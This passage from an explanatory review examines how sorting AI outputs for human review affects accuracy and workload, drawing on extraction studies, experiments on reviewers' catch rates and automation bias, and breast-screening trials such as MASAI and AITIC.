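*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in a 133-column table from reports of prostate cancer trials. One AI agent receives each whole report, including images of the pages, and another searches the text for relevant passages. A third agent decides the final value, and a verifier rereads the cited page. If the first two agents disagree, or the verifier cannot reproduce the value, the cell goes to a person.

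That queue contained 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors. Correcting them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random would have raised it to 93.0%. The search agent alone was slightly more accurate than the full system, and random review of its output would have raised accuracy to 93.5%. The triage adds 1.75 percentage points over that simpler alternative.

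The other 60% of the errors were in cells that nobody reviewed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula for the error rate in such a tier:

overall error rate × (1 − share of errors in the queue) / (1 − share of outputs in the queue)

For EviSearch, the error rate in the unreviewed tier is 8.3% × 0.6/0.844, or about 6%, not much better than the 8.3% for the whole table before review. If a system got 30% of its outputs wrong, a queue that was just as good at finding errors would leave 21% of the unreviewed tier wrong. A result like "40% of the errors in 15.6% of the cells" therefore can't show what error rate to expect from a less accurate system.

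Further review brought much smaller gains. The next cells to review were those that both agents had left empty. Including them would raise accuracy to 98.0% but require people to check 63.4% of the table. Reviewing each 1% of the cells added about 0.23 points of accuracy in the original queue, compared with about 0.06 among the empty cells.

All the agents and the verifier run on one model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they differ mainly in what they see of the document. If the model misunderstands a trial report in every form it is shown, the agents would agree on a wrong value. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, scored each value by comparing it with the clinicians' reference.

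### Moving effort to the hard cases

Triage can improve quality without saving any labour. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, before large language models were in common use. In their study, doctors and an algorithm used photographs of the retina to decide whether patients needed to see a specialist for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%, so full automation looked like the best choice.

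But the algorithm was worse than the doctors on some photographs. Raghu and colleagues trained two further networks, one to predict the algorithm's errors and one to predict the doctors'. They gave the algorithm the photographs where its predicted advantage over the doctors was largest, and divided the doctors' effort among the rest. If the total number of doctors' opinions equals the number of photographs, automating half the photographs leaves two opinions for each of the others. The error rate fell to about 3.5%, or 35 errors in 1,000 photographs, compared with 55 when the same number of opinions was spread evenly.

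The algorithm made no errors on the 44% of photographs with the highest triage scores. So even a hospital that considered a machine's error far worse than a doctor's could have automated a large share of the work. Both results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers found the best share to automate and the error-free group using the same photographs on which they report the results.

Unlike the other replays, this one used real human mistakes. For each photograph sent to doctors, the simulation drew from opinions that individual doctors had given and compared them with a panel's verdict. It couldn't show whether doctors would have judged differently if they had known that the easy photographs had been removed.

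### Faultless reviewers

All items that a person reviews count as correct in the neuroimaging, line-of-therapy and EviSearch replays. Ahuja and colleagues state that this makes their accuracy after review an upper bound. The assumption always overstates how much triage improves on no review.

Assuming that reviewers catch every error can bias a comparison between triage and full review in either direction, because full review also gets a perfect score. Every error in the auto-accept tier then counts against triage, although real reviewers would have missed some of those errors under full review. In a workflow with one kind of review, like EviSearch, the assumption therefore exaggerates the loss of quality from triage, provided that reviewers are equally good in both workflows. Testing that condition requires experiments with people.

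A quick check changes this, because assuming perfect reviewers means assuming that a short look catches as much as a full one. In the neuroimaging replay, triage leaves 43 more errors than full review if reviewers are perfect. If full review instead catches 90% of errors and a quick check 60%, as in the earlier worked example, full review misses about 4 of the 43 errors in the auto-accept tier, while triage misses all 43. In the quick-check tier, triage misses 36 of the 90 errors and full review misses 9. The gap grows from 43 errors to about 66, so the perfect-reviewer assumption favoured triage here.

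The reference answers can bias the results too. When the reference is wrong and the AI is right, the replay records an error that didn't happen, which makes triage look worse. When the AI and the reference contain the same mistake, the replay misses a real error.

### Review time that nobody measured

The 59% saving in the neuroimaging replay depends on effort weights that Sanlier and colleagues describe as assumptions, not measured times. Every full review has the same weight, whether the field is a publication year or a validation method. But more than half of the auto-accepted items were simple, while about 70% of the items left for full review were complex. If a medium field takes twice as long to review as a simple one and a complex field four times as long, the saving falls from 59% to about 42%.

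The weights also ignore the time it takes to open a paper and find one's way around it. On average, each paper had about ten fields that were auto-accepted, four that needed a quick check and eight that needed full review, so a reviewer would still have to read nearly every paper, which lowers the saving further. But a reviewer choosing among four candidate answers may be faster than one starting from nothing, which would increase the saving.

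The line-of-therapy study measures review effort by the number of patients reviewed rather than the time spent reviewing them. Its method scores each patient by multiplying a probability for every change of treatment, so patients with long histories tend to get low scores and be reviewed first. These patients probably take longer than average to review, in which case the share of clinicians' time saved would be smaller than the share of patients skipped.

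Replays also start with the correct answers, so they leave out the work of checking an audit sample and understate the effort triage takes. For a table of only 1,994 items, an audit could use up a good part of the effort saved.

### A simulation with fallible reviewers

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) avoids some of these problems by assuming that reviewers succeed only some of the time and charging for every minute of their work. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states in which payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to fund part of those benefits, so they have a strong reason to check decisions before paying. Caseworkers make these decisions, not an AI system, but the question of which ones to check is the same.

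The simulation uses federal records of past errors to compare two policies. Under the first, a risk score ranks the cases, and reviewers search the riskiest ones for mistakes. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Under the second, an AI system also flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and reviewers fix 80% of the real errors they check. They check the flags first, then search the unflagged cases.

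Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% limit, 25 could get below it under either policy. In the median jurisdiction, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as adding the flags. That ratio depends heavily on what the simulation assumes about reviewers:

| Assumption changed | Cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of the cost with flags |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 |
| A search takes 20 minutes | 14.0 |
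| A search takes 5 minutes | 3.5 |
| A search succeeds 80% of the time | 2.8 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 |
| The risk score identifies exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 |

Raising reviewers' success rate from 50% to 80% changed the ratio slightly more than giving them perfect risk scores to work from. Studies that compare signals while assuming that reviewers make no mistakes don't vary this success rate, which can matter as much as the signal.

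Adding flags remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every assumption Chohlas-Wood tried, but the simulation generated the flags from the recorded errors rather than using a real AI system. It assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the paperwork and that 80% of its flags would be right. It also assumed that reviewers never turn a correct payment into a wrong one, and that they don't search a case for anything else once they have checked its flags. When Chohlas-Wood lowered reviewers' success with flags from 80% to 60%, the combined policy brought 24 jurisdictions below the limit instead of 26.

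## Experiments on what human reviewers catch and miss

In the worked examples of tiered review, a quick check was assumed to take one minute and catch 60% of errors, and a full review to take five minutes and catch 90%. In experiments, people caught from about 30% to just over 80% of errors, and the rate varied a great deal with the kind of error.

### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers in the United States check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. Each worker checked ten figures, but the results count only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

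Workers caught 82% of the figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the task's definitions, for instance by not covering the whole company. An equal mix of these four kinds of error would give a catch rate of about 67%. Workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, and the result is close to what the worked examples assumed for a quick check.

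Workers also rejected correct figures. To recognise that one figure was right, they had to know that companies can account for purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% accepted it.

Some of the missed errors may come from *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Beck and colleagues tested several possible influences on this bias. For one of them, they required half the workers to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Making rejection more laborious can therefore lower the catch rate even if overall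 accuracy hardly changes.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Workers who had expressed a more favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong figures. This is only a correlation, and more than half the workers had not taken the survey.

Every worker in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the errors they would have missed without them. Studies in which people judge a case before seeing the AI's advice come closer to showing this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they gave up a correct judgment after wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Under time pressure,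 they did not follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they followed it.

Experience seems to help reviewers catch AI errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the general public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. But experts can also be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions lowered very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46%.

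Experts also missed most of the errors that researchers planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos (*EduPanel*, 2026). They disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

A false-alarm rate of 10% matters a lot when most outputs are right. If reviewers changed every rating they disagreed with, they would fix the real errors they caught but spoil the correct ratings they objected to. Review would then add more errors than it removed wherever fewer than 18.5% of the ratings were wrong, by the formula *b*/(*d* + *b*) with *d* at 0.44 and *b* at 0.10.

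### AI extraction with human verification

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared data extraction by a version of Claude, verified by a person, with work done entirely by people during six ongoing systematic reviews. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced which data judged the results, which covered 9,341 items from 63 studies.

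| | AI extraction, human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or roughly 17 seconds per item at about 148 items per study. Gartlehner and colleagues note that they had trouble tracking time consistently and that classifying errors required subjective judgment. The two-point gain in accuracy is also less certain than it would be with the same number of independent items, because items from the same study are not independent.

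This is good evidence that AI can replace the person who extracts the data first, but it doesn't support releasing items unreviewed, because a person verified the AI's work throughout. Even after that verification, 9.0% of the items were wrong. Missing items were the most common error under both methods, and a reviewer who checks only the values on a list won't notice that one is missing.

In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, AI extraction and human review together took just under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by a person. The AI took 27 seconds of that, and human review took nearly all the rest. Checking took almost 40% as long as manual extraction, which limits the speedup from AI to about two and a half times.

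These studies don't report how many of the AI's errors the reviewers caught. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a randomised trial without AI, gives an idea of how well people check extracted data. In it, 100 postgraduate students extracted results from published trials and then went through a double-checking process. Double-checking reduced the share of trials with errors by about a third, from 64.7% to 44.9% for drug trials and from 59.9% to 39.5% for other trials. A low catch rate therefore isn't limited to AI output.

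Gartlehner and colleagues used versions of Claude from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a plan to repeat the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials. The adjudicator will examine only the items on which the two methods disagree, so errors that both methods make will not be counted.

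### Two layers of checking on one page

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) tested whether a second layer of checking catches what the first one misses. The test used one page of an 1887 directory of French doctors, with about 380 fields such as names, addresses and consulting hours. Two AI models read the page, and a person settled the fields on which they disagreed. Another pair of models and another person did the same separately. A final reviewer then settled the differences between the two results.

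The word error rate is the number of words to change, add or delete to match the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference.

| Stage | Fields corrected | Word error before | Word error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of models and first person | 70 | 0.087 and 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Second pair of models and second person | 100 | 0.069 and 0.141 | 0.008 |
| Final reviewer | 16 | 0.030 and 0.008 | 0.003 |

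The first person accidentally left every field of one entry blank. As a result, 1.8% of the characters in that person's version were wrong, compared with 1.4% for the better of the two models alone. By that measure, the organisation would have done better to accept the model's output without review. The other version still contained the entry, so the second layer exposed the mistake.

Two errors went uncorrected. In one, both models in the second pair dropped a faint accent from the name Douvillé, so the second person had no disagreement to settle. The final reviewer did see the name, because the first person had left it blank, but also missed the accent. In the other, three of the four models misread "Taibout" as "Taitbout". The second person had to choose between that and a different misreading, and picked "Taitbout", so both versions had the same wrong name.

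The improvement from 0.008 to 0.003 took 86 corrections in addition to the second person's 100. The result comes from a single page, and the final reviewer had also settled the second pair's disagreements. Yi expects a separate reviewer to do better.

Yi then used the method on 13,595 fields from other pages, and the models in each pair agreed on more than 85% of them. An audit of 60 agreed fields found no errors, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. Those pages were also easier than average, because Yi had dropped 150 of the original 210 columns of text using criteria that included how often the models disagreed.

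### Highlighting suspect words in translations

Triage can also work within a single output, by marking the parts most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, with three people per language in each of four groups. The other 18 either prepared one set of highlights or scored the results. The 64 documents were medical abstracts and social media posts.

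One group saw no highlights. A second group, meant as a best case, saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. A third saw highlights from a model trained to detect translation errors, and a fourth saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Differences between individuals mattered more, and the effect also depended on the text. After the main task, the translators edited similar documents without highlights, which gave a baseline for each person's speed. Two-thirds of those who had used highlights were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts, some by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators may stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, whereas they can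 fix a highlighted problem of style quickly.

Highlights had opposite effects on the amount of editing in the two languages:

| Highlights shown | Text edited, Italian | Text edited, Dutch | Edits inside highlights, Italian | Edits inside highlights, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | – | – |
| Earlier translators' changes | 12% | 10% | 45% | 53% |
| Trained error detector | 16% | 9% | 22% | 33% |
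| Translation model's uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 21% | 36% |

With highlights, the Italian translators edited more than twice as much, and the Dutch translators about a third less. Each group had only three people, so some of these differences may reflect who was in it, although Sarti and colleagues found the pattern in all the translators for each language.

Overall quality scores after editing differed little between the groups. Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a negated statement or a changed number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them. Most of the translators still thought the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

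Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights with the edits of translators who hadn't seen any, and found that they matched the edited words better than random highlights did. But accurate highlights don't necessarily save work. Even with the best highlights, about half of the edits fell outside them, so translators still had to read everything. Some said they had ignored the highlights and checked each sentence because the highlights missed errors. Translators also left most of the highlighted text unchanged, and segments with more highlighting took longer to edit. Highlights don't show how to correct an error, so they save little time when most of the work is in the correction.

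The simulation of food benefit payments assumed that AI flags halve checking time and greatly raise reviewers' success rate. The translation experiment supports a smaller gain in errors caught and no reliable time savings. A flag on a pay stub is more specific than a highlighted word, so the assumption could still hold for pay stubs, but it needs to be tested separately. The translators in QE4PE were also responsible for the whole text, unlike reviewers who never see the auto-accepted outputs.

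### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005 with an artificial version of airport baggage screening. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

One cause is that searchers who rarely find anything inspect less of the image before deciding that nothing is there, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Another, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that people get used to giving the "absent" response and sometimes give it before they have finished searching. Training does not remove the effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in radiologists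 and airport screeners.

Most of this research involves searching images, but the effect also appears when people classify items one at a time, which is closer to reviewing AI outputs. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

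Adding reviewers did not help at that level. If each person has a probability *p* of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three people err independently, their majority vote catches more cancerous cells than one person would only if each person's chance of catching one, *p*, is above one half. With *p* at 48.9%, the vote would catch 48.4%, slightly fewer than one person alone. In the experiment too, misses rose at 10% prevalence as Epping and colleagues added votes, but fell at 25% and 50%.

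The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tested several remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

Epping and colleagues tried a related remedy on a commercial platform where people label medical images. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells people whether they labelled them correctly. Raising the share of cancerous cells in these feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses in the images that needed labels, where the share stayed at 20%, but again increased the rate of false alarms. People's expectations therefore affect how much they miss, even when the true prevalence stays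 the same.

### What sorting does to reviewers

Triage raises the error rate among the outputs that people review, from 7.5% to 24% in the example of 1,000 invoice totals. If the low-prevalence effect applies to this work, reviewers should catch a larger share of the errors after triage.

Whether that makes up for the errors in the auto-accept tier depends on how much the catch rate rises. Let *s* be the share of all errors that reach reviewers, and *d* the catch rate when they review everything. Leaving aside correct outputs that reviewers spoil, triage matches full review only if the catch rate rises to at least

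*d* / *s*

In the invoice example, 60 of the 75 errors reach reviewers, so *s* is 0.8. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors when they check everything would have to catch 87.5% after sorting to match that result, an increase of a quarter. In the baggage experiment, a fifty-fold rise in prevalence increased the catch rate by a third, from 70% to 93%. The threefold rise in the invoice example would probably increase it by less. In the EviSearch replay, the signal was weaker and the review queue contained only 40% of the errors, so even perfect reviewers could not have matched a full review that caught more than 40% of them.

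The errors left in the queue may also be harder to catch. In the neuroimaging replay, about 70% of the items left for full review came from complex fields, and Beck's workers caught far fewer errors when spotting them required understanding the rules. A higher share of errors in the queue could raise the catch rate, while harder cases could lower it. None of these experiments gave reviewers the same AI outputs both sorted and unsorted, so the net effect of sorting on catch rates can only be inferred from separate findings.

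The label "low risk" may also make reviewers in the quick-check tier careless. Epping's feedback experiment makes this plausible, since it changed people's expectations without changing the true prevalence. But seeing three right or three wrong AI figures at the start made no difference to Beck's workers, so a mild hint about quality may have little effect.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics designed an experiment in 2015 that would have tested such labels more directly. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) describes the plan. Online workers would choose job titles for 24 fictional injury reports, and only some would see computer-suggested titles. The instructions would describe the software as either highly accurate or still prone to mistakes, and some workers would also see the probability that each suggestion was right. In half the cases, those probabilities would conflict with what the report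 implied, to test whether workers trusted the number over their own reading. The bureau does not appear to have published the results.

The low-prevalence effect may be most serious in audits of the auto-accept tier, where nearly every output is right. Auditors who missed 30% of errors, as the baggage searchers did at 1% prevalence, would need 427 clean checks instead of 299 to show an error rate below 1%. Mixing known errors into the audit sample would let an organisation measure its auditors' catch rate. It would also make errors less rare for the auditors, but it would require extra checking and probably cause more false alarms.

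## Trials of AI triage in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled more than 100,000 women from the national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. It compared radiologists' usual review of breast scans with a review process that sorted the scans by AI score, then followed the women to see which cancers each method had missed.

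### How MASAI sorted the scans

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. If it looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) found that double reading detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

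MASAI randomly assigned half the women to standard double reading. For the other half, a commercial AI program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

Besides sorting the scans, the AI showed radiologists every scan's score. On scans scoring 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after a first look without them. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

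Lång and colleagues give the number of cancers found at each level among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Scans that scored 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. The 85% figure excludes cancers that the radiologists missed, which are more likely to have low scores. In earlier studies of past scans, the same version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of those diagnosed between screenings.

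### Interval cancers as a measure of residual error

An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that was diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The interval cancer rate was MASAI's main outcome. It is the closest measure of residual error in screening because it covers every woman, whatever her score and however many radiologists read her scan.

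The interval cancer rate is an inexact measure of missed cancers because some interval cancers grow after the scan. When researchers reviewed the earlier mammograms, only about 20–30% showed highly suspicious signs. The rate also omits slow-growing cancers that radiologists missed at one screening and found at the next. Even so, Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

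The outcomes after follow-up come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The counts of readings, cancers found and false alarms come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

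| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

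MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing the risk of missed cancers against the work saved. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Triage passed because 18% is below the margin, but it would have failed with a margin of 10%.

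The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes Gommers and colleagues as saying that the trial lacked the statistical power to show a reduction.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute range of 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. Even at the unfavourable end, triage would save about 3,300 readings for each additional interval cancer. A health service could compare that figure with what its radiologists would achieve by spending the time on other work.

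The interval cancer rate is a better guide than sensitivity to what screening missed, because sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found, including any that would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomly assigned groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

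### What MASAI cannot separate

MASAI tested three changes together. About 92% of scans had one reader instead of two, radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks, and they were instructed to recall most women with the very highest scores. No group had triage without the marks, or the marks with double reading for everyone.

The extra cancers are unlikely to come from using fewer readers. Going from two readers to one for every scan would find about 0.44 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, according to the meta-analysis, and the loss should be smaller if only lower-risk scans get a single reader. The AI group found 1.4 more per 1,000. The AI's help therefore seems to have more than made up for the missing second readings, and a hospital that adopted the triage without the marks could not count on the same result.

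Sorting may also have helped the radiologists directly. Among scans that scored 10, readers found cancer in one in 14, compared with about one in 200 in the control group. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, and partly for this reason, Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores, hoping to reduce missed cancers among high-risk scans and false alarms among low-risk ones. The total number of false alarms hardly changed. Lång and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores did not cause harmful automation bias, but the false-alarm rate doesn't count cancers that radiologists overlooked because the score was low. The interval cancer result is more reassuring on that point.

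At least one human read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports replacing two human readers with one on lower-risk cases, but it did not test accepting AI outputs without human review.

The results also come from a single reading centre with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one brand of X-ray machine and one version of the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that 93.5% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 with a newer version, compared with 87.1% with the version in MASAI. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%. An upgrade can therefore change which cancers get a second reader even if the threshold stays at 10.

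### Modelled triage in Scotland and Germany

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, which tested 17 ways of using a different AI program, Mia, on 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Every woman had standard double reading while the AI ran in the background, so the researchers could calculate afterwards what each triage rule would have done.

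Under one rule, the AI replaced the second radiologist whenever its result matched the first radiologist's. This would have cut readings by 44% and missed one of the 106 cancers that double reading found. Under a more cautious rule, the AI replaced the second radiologist only when neither it nor the first radiologist recommended recall. This would have cut readings by 37% and missed none of the cancers, though with 106 cancers the 95% upper bound on the share missed is 2.8%. Data on interval cancers are not yet available, so the comparison leaves out cancers that double reading missed.

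These savings apply only to scans the AI could read. It rejected another 1,260, about 10% of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. If two radiologists had read each of those, the savings across all scans would be about 39% and 33%. The simulation also assumes that the first radiologist would have made the same decisions knowing that a second might not read the scan.

In the live part of GEMINI, two or three senior radiologists reviewed scans that double reading had cleared but the AI had flagged. They reviewed 1,345 scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Combining this extra review with the cautious triage rule would raise cancer detection by 10.4% and reduce the number of readings by 31% if one radiologist did each extra review, or by 19% if three did.

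Germany's PRAIM study was much larger, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists, but its design was weaker because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI. Some used it mainly for scans it had already labelled normal. This gave the AI group easier cases, so the researchers had to change their analysis to adjust for it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports adjusted estimates of 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0.

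Both groups in PRAIM kept two readers for every scan, so the gain in cancer detection did not come from triage. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI rated highly suspicious, the software showed a warning. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting these warnings. This strengthens the case that radiologists in MASAI found extra cancers because the AI helped with detection, not because second readings were removed.

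Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would happen if nobody read the 57% of scans that the AI labelled normal. Cancer detection would be 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when people read every scan. The difference is small because radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans labelled normal in the AI group. They recalled 1,905 women to find those cancers, or about 95 for each one, while the AI group as a whole had about seven recalls for each cancer found.

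PRAIM also suggests that MASAI's 44% cut in readings overstates the time saved, which MASAI did not measure. Radiologists using the AI in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on scans labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. MASAI removed second readings only for lower-scoring scans, which are probably quicker to read.

### A trial with scans cleared by AI alone

AITIC, a Spanish trial published in March 2026, went further than MASAI by letting the AI clear scans without a radiologist. The details here come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. The trial compared standard double reading with an AI strategy in the same 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, the AI labelled scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. AITIC used the same version of Transpara as MASAI.

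The AI strategy cleared 19,917 scans and cut readings by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. However, it recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, a relative increase of 14.8% against a margin of 5%, so it failed the non-inferiority test on recalls. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it passed, which doesn't fit that margin.)

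Every woman also had standard double reading, so errors in the auto-accept tier could be counted directly. The standard readers found cancer in 11 of the cleared scans, about one in 1,800. They found another 13 cancers in scans that radiologists read with AI support but did not act on. These counts exclude cancers that both strategies missed, and the paired design doesn't allow a comparison of interval cancers.

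The average for the cleared tier combines two kinds of scan with different cancer rates. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which build a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at several angles. That is roughly one in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans, compared with one in 5,000 cleared mammograms. The counts are small, but the difference is a reason to test a separate threshold for each kind of scan.

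The AI strategy found more cancers than standard reading overall. It missed 24 that standard reading caught, but found 54 that standard reading missed. A stricter comparison would be double reading of every scan with AI support. If that had also caught the 11 cancers in the cleared tier, it would have found 239, but each additional cancer would have required about 3,600 more readings.

### From scans to AI outputs

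Transpara's score predicts whether a woman has cancer, whereas the quality signals in the rest of this field predict whether an AI has made a mistake. In MASAI, the radiologists judged the scans themselves and had no AI-written report to check. AITIC is closer to the review of AI outputs because, under its strategy, the AI's "normal" labels went out without review, and labelling a cancer "normal" was an error.

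The main obstacle to applying these results elsewhere is the quality of the signal used to select outputs for human review. In AITIC, the 36% of scans sent to radiologists included 96% of the known cancers. In Wang's test on financial questions, the 30% of answers reviewed included at most 58% of the errors, and EviSearch's review queue contained 40% of the errors in its table. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations for one narrow question, with biopsies to confirm the cancers. Few organisations have a comparable record of their AI system's mistakes.

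Missed cancers are also usually discovered later, through symptoms or another screening, and recorded in a cancer registry. A wrong figure in a contract summary may never be discovered, so a company would have to pay for audits to get the kind of information about missed errors that Sweden got from its registry.

MASAI's design would transfer more easily than its results. A company could set a non-inferiority margin in advance, then randomly assign outputs to triage or to its existing review. People who don't know how each output was reviewed would then count the errors in both groups.

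### What women accept

Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, explored the views of 40 Australian women in group discussions in 2022. The women first watched videos about AI and the evidence on it at that time, then discussed four options: AI working alone, AI assisting two radiologists, AI replacing one of the two, and triage in which AI alone would clear the lowest-risk scans.

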